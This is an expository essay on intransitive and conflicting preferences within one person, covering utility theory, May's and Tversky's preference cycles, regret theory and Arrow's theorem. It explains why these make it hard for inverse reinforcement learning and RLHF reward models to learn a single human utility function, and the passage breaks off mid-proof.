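# Intransitive and conflicted preferences within one person, and the problem of learning a single human utility function

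## What it means to have a single utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. Economists use such functions to describe consumers, and decision theorists use them to define rational choice. Researchers who want an AI system to act on a person's wishes often try to infer that person's utility function from what they do or say. But some patterns of preference can't be represented by any utility function. For example, someone who cares about several things may prefer one job to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

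### Preference relations and ordinal utility

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which specifies, for each pair of options, which one a person prefers or that she prefers neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that for every pair of options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Transitivity also applies to "at least as good as", so if she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, she must be indifferent between A and C.

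For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if a person's preferences meet these two conditions. Both are necessary because of how numbers work. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a person whose preferences follow a numerical scale either prefers one option in each pair or is indifferent between them. "At least as large as" is also transitive among numbers. A cycle, meaning a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself.

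They are also sufficient, and the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* prove it by counting. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so u(x) is no lower than u(y). If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness the person strictly prefers y. In that case y's count includes everything in x's count plus y itself, so u(y) is higher than u(x). Therefore u(x) is at least u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. With the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the same count gives every option a score of 2, which would wrongly mean that the person is indifferent among all three.

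If the set of options is infinite, completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that a utility function exists. Another condition is needed, usually continuity. Someone who ranks jobs by pay, and uses free time only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences, but no utility function represents them if pay and free time can both vary continuously. Preference cycles don't depend on this technicality, because they can occur with only three options.

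The utility function in this theorem is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. If a person ranks A over B over C, the count gives 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking.

### What cardinal utility adds

Ordinal numbers can't be used to weigh risks, because they show only the order of outcomes. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

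A cardinal utility function fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. The standard way to construct one, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask a person to choose between options that include lotteries. If she ranks job A over B over C, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offer her either B for certain or a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 3/4, then u(B) = 3/4, which places B three quarters of the way from C to A. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

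This construction takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what that requires. Her preferences over all lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
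- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.

An expected utility function exists if and only if all four conditions hold.

Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, a ticket drawn from a hundred decides the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people prefer 33 tickets paying $2,500 to 34 tickets paying $2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. The two problems differ only in the prize on 66 tickets, and within each problem those tickets pay the same under either option. Someone with these preferences has no expected utility function, but she may still be able to rank every lottery from best to worst. A preference cycle rules out even an ordinal utility function.

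### Three jobs and three rankings

Suppose a woman has three job offers and cares about pay, interesting work and free time. She ranks the jobs on each of these criteria. The table gives 3 to the best job on each criterion and 1 to the worst.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The jobs rank ABC by pay, BCA by interest, and CAB by free time. Each ranking on its own is complete and transitive, and each column of scores is a utility function for its criterion. The scores show only the order of the jobs, so A's 3 for pay and B's 3 for interest need not represent equal amounts of anything.

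The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls rankings of this kind partial preferences, in contrast to total preferences, which hold all things considered. A single utility function for the woman would have to represent her total preferences. The table does not determine these, because they depend on how she combines the columns. One natural way is to prefer whichever of two options ranks higher on most of the criteria, but this produces a cycle.

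Even when a person has a single utility function, it leaves out the reasons behind the ranking. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can assign a high number to both outcomes, but it does not record that she wants one for the sake of the other. Similarly, a high number for job A would not show whether the person values it for the salary or the free time.

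### Value learning

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from choices, comparisons or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compared this to recognising cats in videos. Nobody can write down a formal criterion for that task by hand, but engineers can train a system to do it from examples. Soares thought human goals might be just as hard to specify directly, and asked how a system could learn them instead. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching form of value learning, which aims to find one utility function that captures what humans care about well enough that a system optimising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves.

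Inverse reinforcement learning is one of the two main approaches to learning a person's utility function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for an agent who acts optimally. People do not act optimally, so later work usually assumes some form of noisy optimality. The most common version is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, she almost always picks the best option.

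Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning. Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and no simple model captures how human behaviour depends on preferences. Both are serious obstacles to finding the right reward function. A person with cyclic preferences raises a more basic problem, because there may be no right reward function to find. Inverse reinforcement learning faces this problem because, as de Font-Reaulx notes, researchers usually treat the human's reward function as a utility function in another notation.

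The other approach fits a reward model to human comparisons. A reward model is a learned function that gives each output or outcome one score, meant to track human preference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the work into two steps: learn a reward function from a user's feedback, then train a policy to maximise it. Applied to language models, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns their marks into scores. If r(x) is the score of option x, and p(x,y) is the probability that a person chooses x over y, then

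p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with β set to 1. Options with equal scores each have a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives it about 0.88. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Because the probabilities depend on the size of the gap, the scores represent more than a ranking. Choice frequencies are used to measure the gaps, roughly as von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between lotteries.

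The model assumes that each option x has a single score, r(x), which stays the same whatever x is compared with. The gap between A and C must therefore equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If a person chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the model implies that she chooses A over C about 88 per cent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the existence of the reward function as an assumption, and cyclic preferences as one way to violate it.

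Newer methods have mostly kept the assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry objective the most common one for reward models. Some systems score several qualities separately, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that they use scalar scores or weighted sums for the final decision, which reintroduces transitivity. Direct preference optimisation, a popular technique, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still contains an implicit reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups it with inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF as methods that assume a reward or utility function can model human preferences well.

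### Cycles, gaps, changes and noise

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that the technique relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify fitting one score, and that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the comparisons are complex, and have many dimensions. These criticisms are fair, but they describe different failures, and fixing one may not fix another, so four cases in particular need to be separated.

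In a preference cycle, a person's preferences are settled but intransitive. For example, a woman may firmly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on a single afternoon, with the same facts in front of her. Her preferences are complete because she has a preference between every pair, but they are not transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

A person's preference between two jobs, A and B, is incomplete when she cannot rank them and does not find them equally good either. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary for A would settle the choice, but here it would leave her just as undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes such gaps by whether anything could resolve them. More facts or more thought might lead her to one definite answer. Several answers might instead be open to her, with nothing yet determining which she will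 reach. Or there may be no answer, because she cannot compare how well A pays with how interesting B is.

Preferences can also change over time or with framing. In January she prefers A to C for the salary, and in June, with a new baby, she prefers C to A for the free time. A recruiter might produce the same reversal within an hour by describing the working hours before the pay. She may have a utility function on each occasion, but no single function covers them all.

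Noise is the mildest case. A person steadily prefers A to B but clicks on B three times out of twenty because she is tired. A single utility function exists, and her choices are imperfect evidence of it. The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry models describe this case.

In recorded data the four can look alike. If she picks A over B in January, B over C in March and C over A in June, the log contains a cycle, although her preferences may never have been cyclic on any one day. A careless click can also create a cycle. Incomplete preferences are even easier to miss, because a person who must choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, completeness holds automatically if preference means nothing more than choice behaviour. Lambert contrasts an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which has no midpoint and so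 forces people to favour one option, with a five-point scale that lets them mark a tie. Even then, a tie could mean either "equally good" or "I can't compare them".

### One person or several

The job table could also describe three friends, one of whom cares only about pay, one only about interest and one only about free time. Their rankings are again ABC, BCA and CAB, but now nobody is conflicted. Each friend has a utility function, and the difficulty arises only if they must agree on a choice. Formally, the same list of preference relations describes both cases, whether the relations stand for aspects of a decision or for different people. This makes it easy to apply results from one case to the other, but also easy to confuse the two.

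Much of the machine-learning literature is about disagreement between people rather than conflict within one person. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to a single reward partly because preferences vary between annotators, the people who label the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons yields a score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, not a neutral human preference. The pooling therefore amounts to an undeclared voting rule. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* mentions both problems together. It describes cyclic patterns in "heterogeneous human feedback" and cites 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose experiments looked for intransitive choices by individuals.

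*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* treats intransitivity and disagreement between annotators as separate problems. Intransitivity arises when different attributes dominate different comparisons, which can occur within one person. Disagreement between annotators adds a technical difficulty, because pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the underlying mix of preferences. That requires rankings of three or more responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise treat alignment with one person and alignment with many as separate theses, and criticise each separately.

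When annotators disagree, a developer who knows which annotator made each choice can fit a separate reward model to each person. If each person's preferences are complete and transitive, each model has a utility function to approximate. But separating the data by person doesn't help when one person's own comparisons form a cycle, because no utility function can represent them.

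## How competing criteria produce circular preferences

### Choosing the option that wins on more criteria

The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. *Stable marriage with general preferences* (Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann, 2014) describes the candidates. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good looking and poor. Partner z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x.

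The partners have the same structure as the three jobs. They rank xyz by intelligence, yzx by looks and zxy by wealth, just as the jobs rank ABC by pay, BCA by interest and CAB by free time. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people with numerous criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, and that utility theory therefore fails to describe many economic choices even approximately. His explanation was that a person prefers whichever option wins on more of the criteria. For the woman with three job offers, this works out as follows:

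- A beats B on pay and free time, and loses on interest.
- B beats C on pay and interest, and loses on free time.
- C beats A on interest and free time, and loses on pay.

Every comparison comes out two to one, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If the 62 students had answered at random, about eight would have chosen x over y, y over z, and z over x, since three choices between pairs have eight possible outcomes. Seventeen did, more than twice as many. But a student who ranked the partners xyz and made a mistake when comparing x with z would also be counted among the seventeen, so the count doesn't show that all of them had settled circular preferences.

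May's rule gives each criterion one vote. The cycle it produces is the voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) point out in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* that few people realise the paradox can also arise within one person. May connected his result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

The cycle can persist when the criteria have unequal weights. Suppose pay carries 40 per cent of the weight, interest 35 per cent and free time 25 per cent. Then A beats B with 65 per cent of the weight, B beats C with 75 per cent, and C beats A with 60 per cent. The cycle of strict preferences breaks only when one criterion carries half the weight or more. Above half, the overall ranking matches the ranking on that criterion. A student who gave looks more than half the weight would have ranked May's partners yzx.

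A cycle also requires an unusual set of options. Leaving out ties, three criteria can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these give a cycle. In those 12, the three rankings are rotations of one another, as with the jobs and May's partners. With two criteria, the rule can't produce a cycle, because whenever the criteria disagree the count is one to one.

### Ignoring small differences

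Two criteria are enough to produce circular preferences if a person ignores small differences on one of them. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience. The employer knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, and so hires the candidate with the higher score only if the scores differ by more than three points. Otherwise, the employer hires the more experienced candidate.

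Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain that a lexicographic order works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters are the same. A semiorder treats small differences as ties. A person following the combined rule chooses by the most important criterion when the options differ enough on it, and by the next criterion when they don't.

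To test whether people choose this way, Tversky designed five lotteries. Each pays its prize with the stated chance and otherwise pays nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as black sectors of a disc, so that small differences in chance were harder to judge than small differences in prize.

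Suppose a person cares most about the chance of winning, but ignores differences of 3/24 or less. Neighbouring lotteries differ by only 1/24, so she goes by the prize and prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. Lotteries a and e differ by 4/24, so she goes by the chance of winning and prefers e to a. These five preferences form a cycle. She decides only one of the ten possible pairs, a and e, by the chance of winning.

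The cycle depends on her threshold. If she noticed every difference in chance, she would always take the better chance and rank the lotteries edcba. If she ignored differences as large as 4/24, she would always take the bigger prize and rank them abcde. Both rankings are transitive, and cycles appear only at thresholds in between. Which lotteries form a cycle also depends on the threshold. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a threshold of 2/24, at which she prefers a to b and b to d, but d to a. An experimenter who uses the same options for everyone will therefore miss cycles in people whose thresholds don't match the spacing of the options. For this reason, Tversky suggested treating each participant as a separate experiment. He found some who chose in circles, although later researchers have disputed his statistics.

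Tversky thought the same thing happened outside the laboratory. He imagined a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a compact car, for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. So do another $47 for a good radio and $64 for power brakes. After several more steps, he has a fully equipped car for $2,593. Now he may prefer the simplest car after all, because he isn't willing to pay $504 for the extras together, although each one seemed worth buying. Tversky offered this as an illustration and had no data on car buyers. But the situation is easy to recognise, and it shows how someone could get into a cycle without making a choice that looked odd at the time.

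Under the lexicographic semiorder, the other criterion implausibly has no influence once the gap on the main criterion exceeds the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 3/24 would prefer e to a even if e paid only ten cents. Psychologists call such rules noncompensatory, because an advantage on one criterion can't make up for a disadvantage on another. Tversky thought the semiorder was probably too restrictive in many situations, so he also proposed a model in which every difference counts.

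### Adding up the differences

In the additive difference model, a person compares two options one criterion at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. If x₁ is the subjective value of option x on criterion 1, and there are n criteria, then

v(x,y) = φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

She prefers x to y when v(x,y) is positive, prefers y when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero. Each φ is a difference function, which turns the size of a gap into its weight in the decision. Larger advantages count for more, and a disadvantage counts against an option as much as an equal advantage counts for it, so φ(−d) = −φ(d). Therefore v(x,y) = −v(y,x). A function with this property is a pairwise preference function. It measures how strongly she prefers one option to another without giving either a separate score, and a system can learn one from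 data much as it learns a reward model.

The job table shows how much the result depends on the difference functions. This calculation assumes that the table's scores are measured amounts, not just ranks, so a gap of 2 is twice a gap of 1 and a point means the same on every criterion. The next table gives the three gaps for each pair of jobs and the value of v under three different functions.

| Comparison | Pay | Interest | Free time | v, signs only | v, linear | v, squares with sign kept |
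|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| B against C | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| C against A | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

If only the sign of each gap counts, as in May's rule, v is positive in every row, and the woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the gaps count in proportion to their size, the advantages and disadvantages cancel, and she is indifferent among all three jobs. If she squares each gap but keeps its sign, v is negative in every row and the cycle reverses, so she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

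In every row, the job named first has two small advantages and one large disadvantage, so it is preferred only if the two advantages together outweigh the disadvantage. If φ raises the size of a gap to the power k and keeps the sign, v is 2 − 2ᵏ in each row. This is positive for any k below 1, where large gaps count less than proportionally, and negative for any k above 1, where they count more than proportionally. The preferences form a cycle in both cases, and only k = 1, which makes v zero in every row, avoids one.

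These cycles don't depend on the exact symmetry of the scores, although the three-way tie does. Suppose A's pay score rises from 3 to 3.2. With linear functions, A is now strictly the best job, but with squares the same cycle remains. If the score rises to 4, squaring no longer gives a cycle, and the woman ranks the jobs A, C, B. When only signs count, raising A's pay score changes nothing, because A already had the best pay.

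### When the additive difference model is transitive

Tversky proved exactly when the model gives transitive preferences, assuming that the difference functions are continuous and increasing. The answer depends on the number of criteria:

- With one criterion, preferences are always transitive.
- With two criteria, they are transitive if and only if the two difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
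- With three or more criteria, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, meaning a constant times d.

With two criteria, preferences can be transitive even if a person doesn't weigh gaps in proportion to their size. If she squares the gaps in both pay and free time, she always prefers the job with the higher total, because the larger of two gaps also has the larger square. Her preferences can become circular when the two functions differ in shape. Suppose she squares gaps in pay but leaves gaps in free time as they are, and three jobs score (1, 4), (2, 2.5) and (3, 1) on pay and free time. Moving from one job to the next gains one point of pay, worth 1, and loses 1.5 points of free time, so she prefers the first job to the second and the second to the third. Moving straight from the first to the third gains two points of pay, worth 4, and loses 3 points of free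 time, so she prefers the third to the first. Her choices resemble those of someone who ignores gaps below a threshold, even though she takes every gap into account.

For three or more criteria, the proof uses ties. If a person is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, transitivity requires her to be indifferent between x and z. The two-criterion result lets us choose units in which all the difference functions are the same function φ. Suppose advantages of a and b on two criteria balance a disadvantage of c on a third, so that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). If x and y differ in this way, and so do y and z, the gaps on each criterion add up, and the total gaps between x and z must also balance. So c, as a function of a and b, must be additive. When b is zero, c equals a, and when a is zero, c equals b. Therefore c = a + b, and φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b). The only continuous functions with this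 property are linear.

If all the functions are linear, v(x,y) is a weighted sum of x's values minus the same weighted sum of y's values, so the weighted sum is a utility function. With three or more criteria, a person who follows the additive difference model therefore has either an ordinary utility function or intransitive preferences somewhere among the options she could face.

The result doesn't show where the violations occur, and a nonlinear function can still rank the few options she actually has consistently, as squaring did when A's pay score was 4. Tversky noted that the violations might be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. But exact linearity on every criterion is a strong requirement, and there is no obvious reason people's comparisons would meet it. Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simplified additive difference model and a model with thresholds to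 Tversky's data and four replications. The additive difference model fitted significantly better for about a fifth of participants, so thresholds probably don't fully explain intransitive choices.

### Regret in choices under risk

A person choosing between gambles can also compare them one possible outcome at a time, as she might compare other options one criterion at a time. According to regret theory, she considers what each gamble would pay in each state of the world and how she would feel about having turned down the other one. Loomes and Sugden note in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that this allows pairwise choices to be intransitive.

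The job table can illustrate regret theory if its columns are read as three equally likely states and its scores as prizes in pounds. Gamble A then pays £3 in the first state, £1 in the second and £2 in the third. B pays £2, £3 and £1, and C pays £1, £2 and £3. Regret theory assigns a number ψ(x,y) to getting x when the other choice would have paid y, multiplies it by the probability of the state, and adds up the results over all the states. This has the same form as the additive difference model, except that ψ need not depend only on the difference between the prizes.

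Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, assume that people are regret-averse, meaning that a large gap between prizes counts for more than the sum of the smaller gaps that make it up. For prizes x > y > z, ψ(x,z) is greater than ψ(x,y) + ψ(y,z). Squaring the gaps does this, since a gap of £2 counts as 4 and two gaps of £1 count as 2 in total. A regret-averse person picks B over A because A pays £1 instead of £3 in the second state, which outweighs its small advantages in the other two states. For the same reason, she picks C over B and A over C. Loomes and colleagues proved that if people are regret-averse, any cycle among three gambles with this arrangement of prizes must run in this direction.

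Someone who only wants the gamble more likely to pay more will have the opposite cycle of preferences. They will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the first gamble in each pair pays more in two of the three states. Butler and Blavatskyy discuss this form of the voting paradox, in which one gamble is "stochastically greater than" a second, the second than a third, and the third than the first.

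Both patterns are striking because each gamble pays £1, £2 or £3 with equal probability, so anyone who maximises expected utility must be indifferent among the three. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved a general result much like Tversky's: if people choose on the basis of regret and don't maximise expected utility, their preferences must be intransitive. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, showed that the first step of the proof fails as originally worded because it left out completeness. In one of their counterexamples, no option is at least as good as any other, and the relation is transitive only because it contains no preferences that could violate transitivity. Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, restated the step with the missing assumptions, which the main theorem already included.

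Loomes and colleagues used regret theory to explain preference reversal. People often put a higher price on a long shot with a large prize than on a safer bet with a smaller one, yet choose the safer bet when they can have either. Let A be the long shot, B the safer bet and C a fixed sum of money. If a person prefers A to C and C to B, A is worth more to her than C and B is worth less. If she also prefers B to A, her preferences form the cycle that regret theory predicts, and she ranks A higher when pricing the bets but B higher when choosing between them.

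Whether regret produces cycles is less clear. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), the violations that regret theory predicts do not appear in experiments that test for them. Even if they do appear in small laboratory gambles, this need not imply intransitive choices about larger decisions such as investments or insurance. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) reached this conclusion in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, using a regret-based model that treats gambles close to each other separately from gambles far apart.

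### Comparing before scoring

In May's rule, the lexicographic semiorder, the additive difference model and regret theory, a person compares options part by part without first giving each option a total score. Tversky described this as working vertically. If the jobs are rows in a table and the criteria are columns, she goes down each column, notes the differences, and then combines them. If she worked horizontally, she would total each row and then compare the totals.

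Horizontal evaluation always gives transitive preferences, however she arrives at the totals. She might value the first £10,000 of a salary far more than the fifth, or care about free time only when the work is dull. As long as each job gets one number that doesn't depend on the alternative, her preferences follow the order of the numbers. Diminishing returns to pay therefore can't cause a cycle by themselves. In the additive difference model, they are already part of the subjective values x₁ and y₁, and the cycles come from how she weighs the difference between those values.

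People still have good reasons to work vertically. Two salaries are in the same units, so it is easier to compare them than to judge how a salary and a number of days off add up. If one job is slightly better on everything, a person going column by column will see this at once, but might miss it by estimating each job's total separately. A person can also cancel out differences that look about equal and think only about what remains. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that the better style of one makes up for the better location of the other, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

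Which method people use probably depends on how the options are presented. Tversky compared two kinds of political campaign. In one, each candidate appears alone and sets out views on every issue, which encourages voters to form an overall opinion of each candidate. In the other, all the candidates respond to one issue before moving on to the next, which encourages voters to compare them issue by issue. Similarly, a woman who reads three job offers on different days may form an overall impression of each job and rank them consistently, but if she compares the same offers side by side, line by line, she may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

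## Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

May's rule turns the woman's three rankings of her job offers into a cycle, but she could combine them in other ways, such as adding up the scores, or putting pay first and using the other criteria to break ties. Elections raise the same question of how to combine rankings, and Condorcet and Borda studied particular voting methods in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them all. He proved that no method does when there are three or more options. Arrow was writing about voters, but his proof also works if each ranking comes from a criterion instead of a person.

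### The five conditions

An aggregation rule turns the rankings by several criteria into one overall ranking. The options and the criteria are fixed in advance, but the rankings are not. Before the woman opens her three offers, she doesn't know which job pays best or leaves her the most free time, so she needs a rule that works whatever the rankings turn out to be. A profile is a list with one ranking for each criterion, such as ABC by pay, BCA by interest and CAB by free time.

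Arrow's first condition requires the rule to give a result for every profile. There are 13 ways to rank three jobs, counting ties, so three criteria allow 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

The result must also be a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. One reason is that a cycle makes choices depend on the order in which a person considers her options. Suppose the woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and narrows the offers down in stages. If she starts by comparing A with B and B with C, she keeps the winners, A and B, and then takes A. If she starts by comparing A with C and B with C, she keeps C and B, and then takes B. The overall ranking here belongs to an individual, so the requirement avoids an objection that critics made to Arrow, that he had no right to expect a society to be as consistent as an individual.

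The rule must respect agreement. If A is strictly better than B on every criterion, the woman must prefer A to B.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the overall ranking of two options depend only on how the criteria rank those two. Adding up rank scores violates this. In the original job table, every job scores 6, so a woman who goes by the totals is indifferent between A and C. If the company offering job B revises its offer so that B has the best pay and the most free time but is the dullest, the rankings become BAC by pay, CAB by interest and BCA by free time. The totals are then 5 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. She now prefers C to A, although neither of those jobs has changed and each criterion still ranks them as before.

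Finally, no criterion may be dictatorial. A criterion is dictatorial if the overall ranking always puts one option above another when that criterion does. Suppose the woman takes the better-paid job whenever two jobs differ in pay, and looks at free time only when they pay the same. Pay is dictatorial even though free time affects some of her choices. Matching her overall ranking of one set of offers does not make a criterion dictatorial, because its strict rankings would have to prevail in every profile.

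Rules that meet four of the conditions are easy to find. Each rule below gives a result for every profile but fails one of the other conditions.

| Rule | Complete and transitive | Respects agreement | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | No dictatorial criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the job that is better on more criteria | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add up the rank scores | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
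| Go by pay, then by free time if pay is tied | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always rank the jobs ABC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictatorial criterion. With only two options, May's rule meets all five conditions as long as there are at least two criteria.

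### A proof for two criteria and three jobs

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) proved the theorem for two people and three options. The proof below follows his main steps, with pay and free time in place of the two people. It assumes that the woman's rule meets every condition except the ban on dictatorial criteria, and shows that either pay or free time must then be dictatorial.

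Suppose A is better paid than B, but B leaves more free time. Because the woman's ranking is complete, she prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. Because irrelevant alternatives don't matter, her answer is the same wherever C ranks on pay and free time. Suppose first that she prefers A. Pay then outweighs free time in one kind of conflict about one pair of jobs, which seems a modest influence.

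Now suppose the jobs, from best to worst, rank A, B, C by pay and B, C, A by free time. The two criteria conflict over A and B exactly as before, so she prefers A to B. Both rank B above C, so she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she prefers A to C, even though C leaves more free time, so her preference follows pay for this pair too. By independence, she must prefer A to C in every profile where A pays more and C leaves more free time, wherever B ranks.

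The same argument works with other rankings. In each row of the next table, one preference follows from an earlier step of the proof and another from agreement between the criteria. Transitivity then gives a new preference that matches the ranking by pay and opposes the ranking by free time.

| Ranking by pay | Ranking by free time | Already established | From agreement | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
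| ABC | BCA | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| BAC | CBA | A over C | B over A | B over C |
| BCA | CAB | B over C | C over A | B over A |
| CBA | ACB | B over A | C over B | C over A |
| CAB | ABC | C over A | A over B | C over B |

Together with the original preference for A over B, these cover every possible conflict between the two criteria. The criterion that prevails on one pair therefore prevails on every pair, in both directions.

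In the remaining case, A pays more than B and both leave equal free time. Suppose C ranks between A and B on pay, and above both on free time. Pay prevails in the conflict between A and C, so the woman prefers A to C. Both criteria rank C above B, so she prefers C to B and, by transitivity, A to B. By independence, she prefers A to B wherever C ranks. The same reasoning works for any other pair, so pay is dictatorial.

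If she had preferred B in the original conflict, the same argument with the criteria exchanged would make free time dictatorial. The only other possibility is that she is indifferent between any two jobs on which the criteria conflict. The rankings in the job table, ABC by pay and CAB by free time, rule this out. Both criteria rank A above B, so she prefers A to B. They conflict over B and C and over A and C, so she would be indifferent within each of those pairs. But if she prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, transitivity requires her to prefer A to C. This contradiction completes the proof.

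May's rule leads to the same contradiction when there are two criteria. It can't produce a cycle of strict preferences in that case, but it makes the woman prefer A to B while being indifferent between B and C and between C and A.

In 1950, Arrow derived the condition that the rule respects agreement from two other conditions. The first is that moving an option up in someone's ranking must never count against it, and the second is that no overall preference may be fixed in advance, regardless of the individual rankings. Later versions of the theorem, including the one here, assume agreement directly.

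### More criteria and more options

Having more than three options doesn't help, because a rule that could rank four jobs satisfactorily could also rank three of them. Arrow noted that the result holds for any number of people. The general proof applies the same argument to groups of criteria.

A group of criteria is decisive if, for any options x and y, the woman prefers x to y whenever every criterion in the group ranks x above y. The group of all the criteria is decisive because her rule respects agreement. The spreading argument also works for groups, so a group that prevails over all the remaining criteria on one pair of options is decisive for every pair.

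The next step is to show that a decisive group with more than one member always contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose pay and interest together are decisive, and the jobs rank as in the original table, ABC by pay, BCA by interest and CAB by free time. B is better than C on both pay and interest, so the woman prefers B to C. There are now two possibilities:

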